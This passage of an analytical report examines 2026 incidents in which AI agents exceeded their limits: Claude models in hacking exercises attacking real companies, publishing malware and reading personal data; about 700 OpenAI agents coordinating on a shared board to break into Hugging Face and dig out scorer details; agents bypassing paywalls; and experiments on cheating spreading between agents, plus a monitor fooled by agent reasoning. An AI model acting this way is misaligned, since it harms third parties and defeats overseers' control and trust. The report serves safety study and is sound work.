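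The runs took between 10 and 34 hours, and the three that Anthropic analyzed most closely had about 1,300, 1,900 and 2,100 steps. A small chance of a lapse at each step could easily add up in runs that long.

### What happened in each incident

Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. In the run Anthropic studied in most detail, the model spent about 1,800 steps attacking its assigned target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It noted in its reasoning that the website was real, but it took the company for part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network. It downloaded user data, deleted a user's account and carried on until it lost access. The model recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but that never led it to stop.

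Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet by step 30. By step 69 it had decided to publish malicious software in a public registry, under a package name that the fictional company's staff were supposed to install. At step 82 it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then dismissed the concern, partly because the systems it saw showed the year as 2026. It interpreted later signs that the environment was real as realistic details of the simulation. More than 1,300 steps later it published the software, which 15 real systems installed. The model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It was preparing another package when the session timed out.

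The third incident involved an internal research model. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched for it and reached the internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It mistook neighboring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. More than 450 steps after the break-ins began, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

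Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on September 9. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then looked elsewhere, entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, which ended when it used up its token budget. An ordinary error left the agent with no honest way to finish, much as in the labelled runs where agents faked results once they were stuck.

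The harmful part began about 4% of the way through Mythos 5's run, 58% of the way through the research model's and 88% of the way through Opus 4.7's. Three runs are too few for a statistical test, but in each the harmful part began soon after the agent found real systems it could use.

### From mistaken belief to recklessness

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values. It argued that the models had been wrong about what environment they were in, arguably with good reason. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

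By September, Anthropic had decided that it had relied too much on the models' own explanations. It now blamed biased reasoning, where a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, where it keeps pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The change matters for the accumulation argument because an agent that would go ahead whatever it believed is making a choice, which it would probably make again, rather than carrying over a wrong belief that it formed early and never revisited.

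Anthropic tested whether changing Mythos 5's belief that the systems were fake would change its actions. It restarted the model at step 67, as the model was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of restarts in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of restarts. Mythos 5 was therefore reckless in the ordinary sense of the word, because it was willing to act as long as the target might be fake.

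In another test that started from the same step, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time. The two tests covered different numbers of steps and probably counted different things. Both rates are far too high to come from a tiny risk at every step. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never went ahead from that step, but they were continuing another model's work.

Earlier steps also influenced Mythos 5's later judgments. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to the plan, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. By step 250 the figure was about 15%, and it fell to almost zero after the software replaced the older text with a summary. It rose back to about 40% after a second summary, so the belief depended partly on what the record of the run contained. When fresh copies of the model saw the results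 of its commands one at a time, they judged 79% of the results probably real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described only 1% that way.

The model's own recent actions also seem to have weakened the effect of its instructions. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder came last, in 40% when three more steps followed it, and in none without it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", and it seems similar to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found for errors. But the model may simply respond most strongly to the latest message. Putting three steps of harmless work after the reminder would help distinguish these explanations.

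Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it believed it had permission. A record showing that the business was long established hardly changed how often it engaged with the company's system (67% of restarts, compared with 69% without the record). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those restarts it only read from the system. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. So Opus 4.7 was more mistaken about permission than indifferent to it, but it made little effort to check, questioning who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of restarts. When Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had.

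Four runs of the same exercise ended in attacks on the same company, which tiny independent chances would almost never produce. Anthropic doesn't report how many other runs there were, so we can't calculate how often Opus 4.7 made this choice. The four runs may also not be fully independent, because the model found accounts on the company's system that other AI agents had probably left there.

### How lucky the research model was to stop

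The restarts also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account, which was that the research model had stopped. When Anthropic returned the model to the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of restarts, so the original stop did not reflect a general tendency to stop.

The product formula applies to stopping as well as to going wrong. If an agent has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten steps, half of runs will stop within about 120 steps and 94% within 500. But if its decisions are closely linked, an agent that continues now may continue indefinitely. Anthropic raises both possibilities and doesn't know which is right. The 5.5% also depended on evidence that the company was real. It fell to zero when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, so the chance of stopping may not accumulate unless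 the agent keeps encountering such evidence.

Anthropic replayed the stretch in which the model had tested the internet, and the model again wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated. But it was willing to quit if it had a legitimate way to do so. When given a working command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty, it gave up within four steps of losing its target in every restart. When restarted from the point where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps in only 40% of restarts. A legitimate way to quit also helped in ImpossibleBench, where GPT-5 cheated much less once it could flag a task and stop.

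Some outsiders still held a view close to the July reading. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents "a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures". This explains well how the models were able to act on real systems, since all four incidents came from one company's exercises and closing the connection would have prevented them. But it doesn't explain why models behaved so differently when Anthropic restarted them from the same point.

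### What the scans can measure

Three incidents turned up among the 141,006 runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. Few of those runs may have offered a real opportunity to misbehave, since an agent that finds the flag quickly has little reason to attack anybody else. The published counts don't show how often agents took such an opportunity when they had one. The six bad runs would be 10% of the opportunities if only 60 runs combined an open connection with a task the agent couldn't finish, and 0.004% if all 141,006 did.

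The July search also missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access, including the run with the fourth incident. Adding one to the numerator would not correct the rate, because the denominator should also grow by the size of that set, which Anthropic doesn't give.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Finding all four is a weak test of the search, because a method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time.

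When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The scan did find this run, but a reviewer that reads an agent's justifications may miss others like it.

A much better estimate of how often models act on real systems when they can comes from a test in which the connection was open on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained such actions.

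| What the rate covers | Total | Runs with a serious violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wider scan | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Runs in the July review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 in the UK AISI challenge | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercise | 150 | 123 | 4 in 5 |

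The UK AISI rate is almost 5,000 times the rate in the July review. Most of the gap probably comes from how many of the runs offered an opportunity, though the definitions also differ and the first three rows include other models. The UK rate describes a single challenge, and with 43 runs the true figure could be from 10% to 36%. The simulated exercise is not a neutral estimate either, because its auditor tried to provoke harm, and in every harmful run the model correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake.

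Mythos 5's actions in the UK challenge were also clustered. If its 17 actions had been spread at random across the 43 runs, about 14 runs would have contained at least one, but only 9 did. One action may have led to the next, or several may have been part of a single plan.

All of these counts leave out milder conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions that models in the company's own tests had used various other configuration mistakes without compromising any outside system. A search for serious harm would miss those cases, even if the agent's decision was much the same.

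### Working around obstacles

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes other cases, in which Claude models exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data without the required token or fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

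According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. For example, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a weakness in the university's server. Mythos 5 took data from a state agency's public dashboard without paying the fee. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* appears to describe the same case, in which the data were total vote counts and not voters' records.

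In these cases, Claude seems to repeatedly face the same decision about whether to treat an obstacle as a technical problem or as a restriction. Most obstacles in an agent's work are technical problems, such as a failed command, and the agent recovers by trying another way. The same habit produces a violation when the obstacle is a restriction someone has set. If this is right, violations do add up over a long run, but with the number of restrictions the agent meets rather than the number of steps it takes.

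Anthropic's training experiments give this idea some support. Some of its training tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic excluded early versions of these tasks from Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version of the model trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Learning to stop in some situations apparently carried over to others, though the scale measured the model's reasoning in simulations, not how often it worked around restrictions.

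A single general habit can't be the whole explanation, however. Opus 5 never went ahead when Anthropic restarted it at Mythos 5's decision point, but it almost always went ahead when restarted at the point where the research model had turned to its target's neighbors. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on how it interprets the particular obstacle.

Claude worked around a restriction in most of the cases that Anthropic chose to report, but this doesn't show how often Claude worked around the restrictions it met. The report could look the same if Claude had stopped at 9,990 restrictions and worked around ten.

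The false tip to the police doesn't fit the pattern, because the model faced no obstacle. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 it landed on a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and filled in the tip form with an invented sighting. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, so this was probably an error of judgment and not a knowing breach.

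This is the Claude case closest to the simple accumulation argument. An agent that fills in forms on random pages will eventually reach one where a routine action does harm. Estimating that risk requires knowing how many pages the model visited and how often it would submit the same form again, and Anthropic has published neither.

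## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face together, and most of them joined after others had begun. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, each Claude agent attacked real systems on its own. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the Hugging Face attack.

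The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to capture a flag. Some exercises are impossible by mistake, because the flag can't be reached through that flaw. The benchmark's creators think 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible for this reason. OpenAI counts 198 that no model has ever solved, according to its technical report on the incident.

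On July 8, OpenAI started ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents, some of which could work for days. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From a request for help to an attack

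Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
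|---|---|
| July 8, afternoon | Some agents start a first, smaller message board |
| July 8, late evening | An agent unaware of that board starts the main one |
| July 9, morning | Agents break into a system that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running |
| July 10, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and posts them |
| July 11, 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose private files |
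| July 11, 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12, 01:30 | Many runs stop at once, including those of the attack's main coordinators |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

The attack faded mainly because those runs stopped, probably when some outside process ended them. No one knows how far the agents would have gone otherwise. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

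The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding information about the scorer, rather than the answers. Within hours of the main board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped the information would help them get past this check. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage.

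According to METR, the check didn't exist, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. The attack therefore depended partly on an early error, which agents passed to one another for days. Correcting it might have ended many of the runs before the attack began. But while the error explains why the agents looked for more information about the scorer, it doesn't explain why they broke into a company to get it.

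### What each agent decided

METR followed 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. If an agent took 1,000 steps during the attack, a 0.23% chance of joining at each step would be enough for 90% of agents to join, so the high share alone doesn't prove that each agent made a decision it would repeat.

The timing is stronger evidence. About 20% of the agents on the board were already involved in the early morning of July 11, when one of them showed that it could read private files. That was 19 hours after the credentials appeared. If agents had kept joining at the same average rate, about 30% would have been involved 12 hours later, but by then the vast majority were. Agents joined when a promising opportunity appeared, which fits single decisions much better than a constant risk at every step.

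The agents' reasoning also makes a simple slip unlikely. METR found agents that acknowledged the attack was outside their task, and none that concluded it was part of the task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, METR checked only 10 to 30 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for this finding.

METR also had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. A quarter mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labor. Those agents may have treated the board as a source of legitimate instructions, especially since OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check them in detail.

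The 90% figure doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents in general, because the 533 agents had already spent hours on a board mostly about cheating. Most of the tens of thousands of agents launched never used the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part in the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Run length may therefore have mattered mainly by giving agents time to find the board, since they needed little time to join the attack once they were there.

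Nobody has restarted the agents to see whether they would join again. OpenAI shut down the research model after the incident, and METR could not query it. OpenAI built a new test of how often agents compromise systems outside their ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the agents ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. This suggests that whatever willingness these agents had depended heavily on the setup, as it did in the Claude restarts.

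### The few that held back

According to METR, one agent saw that another was probably uploading malicious files to Hugging Face and refused to take part in this "malicious activity". A second agent found a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It left them running because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using the stolen credentials.

A third agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had reached through the hacked Modal system. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed. The vetoing agent appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and first read the company's private files. It could evidently recognize and enforce a limit, but it is strange that it objected to the email and apparently not to reading private files.

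These cases don't show what share of the agents refused. Up to a tenth of the 533 agents did not quickly join, but some of them may have been busy with their own tasks.

No agent alerted a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 0.25% chance of alerting a human, at least one would have done so 95% of the time. The true chance in this situation was therefore probably lower, unless the agents' choices were closely linked. But the agents had no obvious way to reach a person. One noted that there was no user to notify, and another thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Some of them might have behaved differently if they had been given a reporting tool.

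### One first message among thousands

An attack like this doesn't require every agent to have the idea of contacting others. Suppose OpenAI launches 20,000 agents and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting a message board. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^20,000 ≈ 63%

This is the accumulation argument applied across agents instead of steps. The act can be so rare that a developer would almost certainly miss it in testing. A test of 300 agents would have a 98.5% chance of producing no message board.

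The first act doesn't have to look dangerous either. The first message on the main board asked for help with a broken exercise, and it became dangerous because other agents could read and answer it.

The real first acts were probably much more common than in this example. On July 8 alone, agents started two boards about five hours apart, apparently independently. If the expected number of new boards were one, there would still be two or more 26% of the time, so that day alone is weak evidence. But OpenAI traces the first message of this kind to May 12, when an agent in training asked other agents for a file missing from its task. Agents also used another board in late June, until OpenAI replaced the service that hosted it.

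OpenAI also found that training had reinforced the habit. When agents improvised a way to communicate and then did well on their task, the reward made similar behavior more likely. In one of the training runs that led to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The 20,000 chances were not independent, even before any agent read a message, because most of the agents that used the board ran on the same model. Anything that made one of them likely to look for companions affected thousands of others too. A developer who treated the first message as a freak event would expect a long wait before the next.

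### Whether the agents slid into it

Over five days the agents went from asking for help to taking private code from a company. In one sense this was a chain of small steps, each making the next easier. Agents used the system they had broken into on July 9 as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, and each success there gave them access to something new. Successes also drew in more agents. After one agent read Hugging Face's files, hundreds dropped other projects to help.

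It is less clear that individual agents gradually became more willing to do harm. Agents that first found the board during the attack joined very quickly, without having taken part in the earlier steps. Agents were also willing to enter other people's systems early on. In May, agents in training had already used strangers' exposed credentials to create repositories on Hugging Face. Agents broke into the Modal customer's system less than ten hours after the main board began. Over those five days, the agents' abilities seem to have grown much more than their willingness to do harm.

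Much of what carried over was on the board rather than in any one agent's memory. A newcomer could read in a few minutes what others had taken days to work out, including the mistaken belief about the scorer, and could see that hundreds of others had already joined. A newcomer's quick decision therefore doesn't show that it would have attacked Hugging Face without that history.

To separate the two, someone could give a fresh agent the stolen credentials and the same impossible task, but no messages from other agents. The transcripts can show what an agent read before it acted and what reasons it gave, but not what it would have done without those messages.

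The record is also limited to agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group of agents that had impossible tasks but never found the board. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. In a check against known times, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but where clues were sparse, they could be off by hours. The estimates are accurate enough for the broad timeline, but not always for deciding which of two agents acted first.

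AI also did most of the reading. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that they could only spot-check. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. The findings about the attack's size and main events are fairly reliable, because the attack also left traces in the message board and in Hugging Face's own systems, but claims about what most agents thought or intended are less reliable.

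### How cheating spreads between agents

Nobody can rerun the attack without the message board, but Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School has tested how other agents' behavior affects a much milder offense, cheating on programming tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. In most experiments, agents could also open a file with their teammates' code, often labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

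When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems, because the figures seem to come from teams in which the first cheats arose spontaneously, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead its teammates to cheat too.

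Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by planting the cheats. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. Luna's 44% rate without a cheat in view was far above 7%, probably because of a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents that read this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it.

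Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw its six neighbors' latest code, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 others were always honest. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 submissions involved cheating, so having a cheating neighbor doesn't always lead an agent to cheat.

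A teammate's cheat may give an agent permission to cheat, or it may show the agent how. Vaid found evidence for both. When a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. The message board offered both kinds of encouragement, since it contained working tools and evidence that others were using them.

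Copying also depends on the model and on what else the agent reads. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In one experiment with unlabeled code, a cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat: 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

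These experiments involved short programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. An agent that copies a trick to pass a faulty test might still refuse to break into a company. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, was one of the models that copied cheats.

### What copying does to the arithmetic

Suppose a company launches 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of cheating on its own. If they can't see one another, there is a 63% chance that at least one cheats, but more than five almost never do. Now suppose every agent sees the first cheat in time to copy it, and 90% do. In 37% of launches nobody cheats, and in the other 63% about 900 agents do. The average share of agents that cheat rises from 0.1% to about 57%, even though no agent is more likely to cheat when alone.

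The product formula still gives the right probability of a first cheat, because until then the agents have no cheating to copy. After that, they can copy one another, so their separate probabilities can no longer be multiplied. Tests of single agents would put the cheating rate at 0.1%, which is far too low for agents working together.

Running more agents in one shared environment doesn't solve this problem. In this example, more than a third of launches with 1,000 agents would have no cheating at all, so one such launch doesn't count as 1,000 clean tests. The company would need about 300 separate launches without mass cheating to show that it happens in fewer than 1% of launches.

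Agents on the OpenAI board also affected one another's runs in ways other than copying. Some gave up their own chance of a good score to gather information for the others. One agent promised to try an experiment that would probably ruin its run, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word because the result could "save hundreds", and the first agent seems to have agreed.

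The same problem affects any estimate of how often such attacks happen. For that purpose, the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the attackers would be 3.5% of them, but that doesn't mean each agent in a future launch would have a 3.5% chance of attacking someone. There might be no attack at all if no agent started a board, and hundreds of attackers again if one did.
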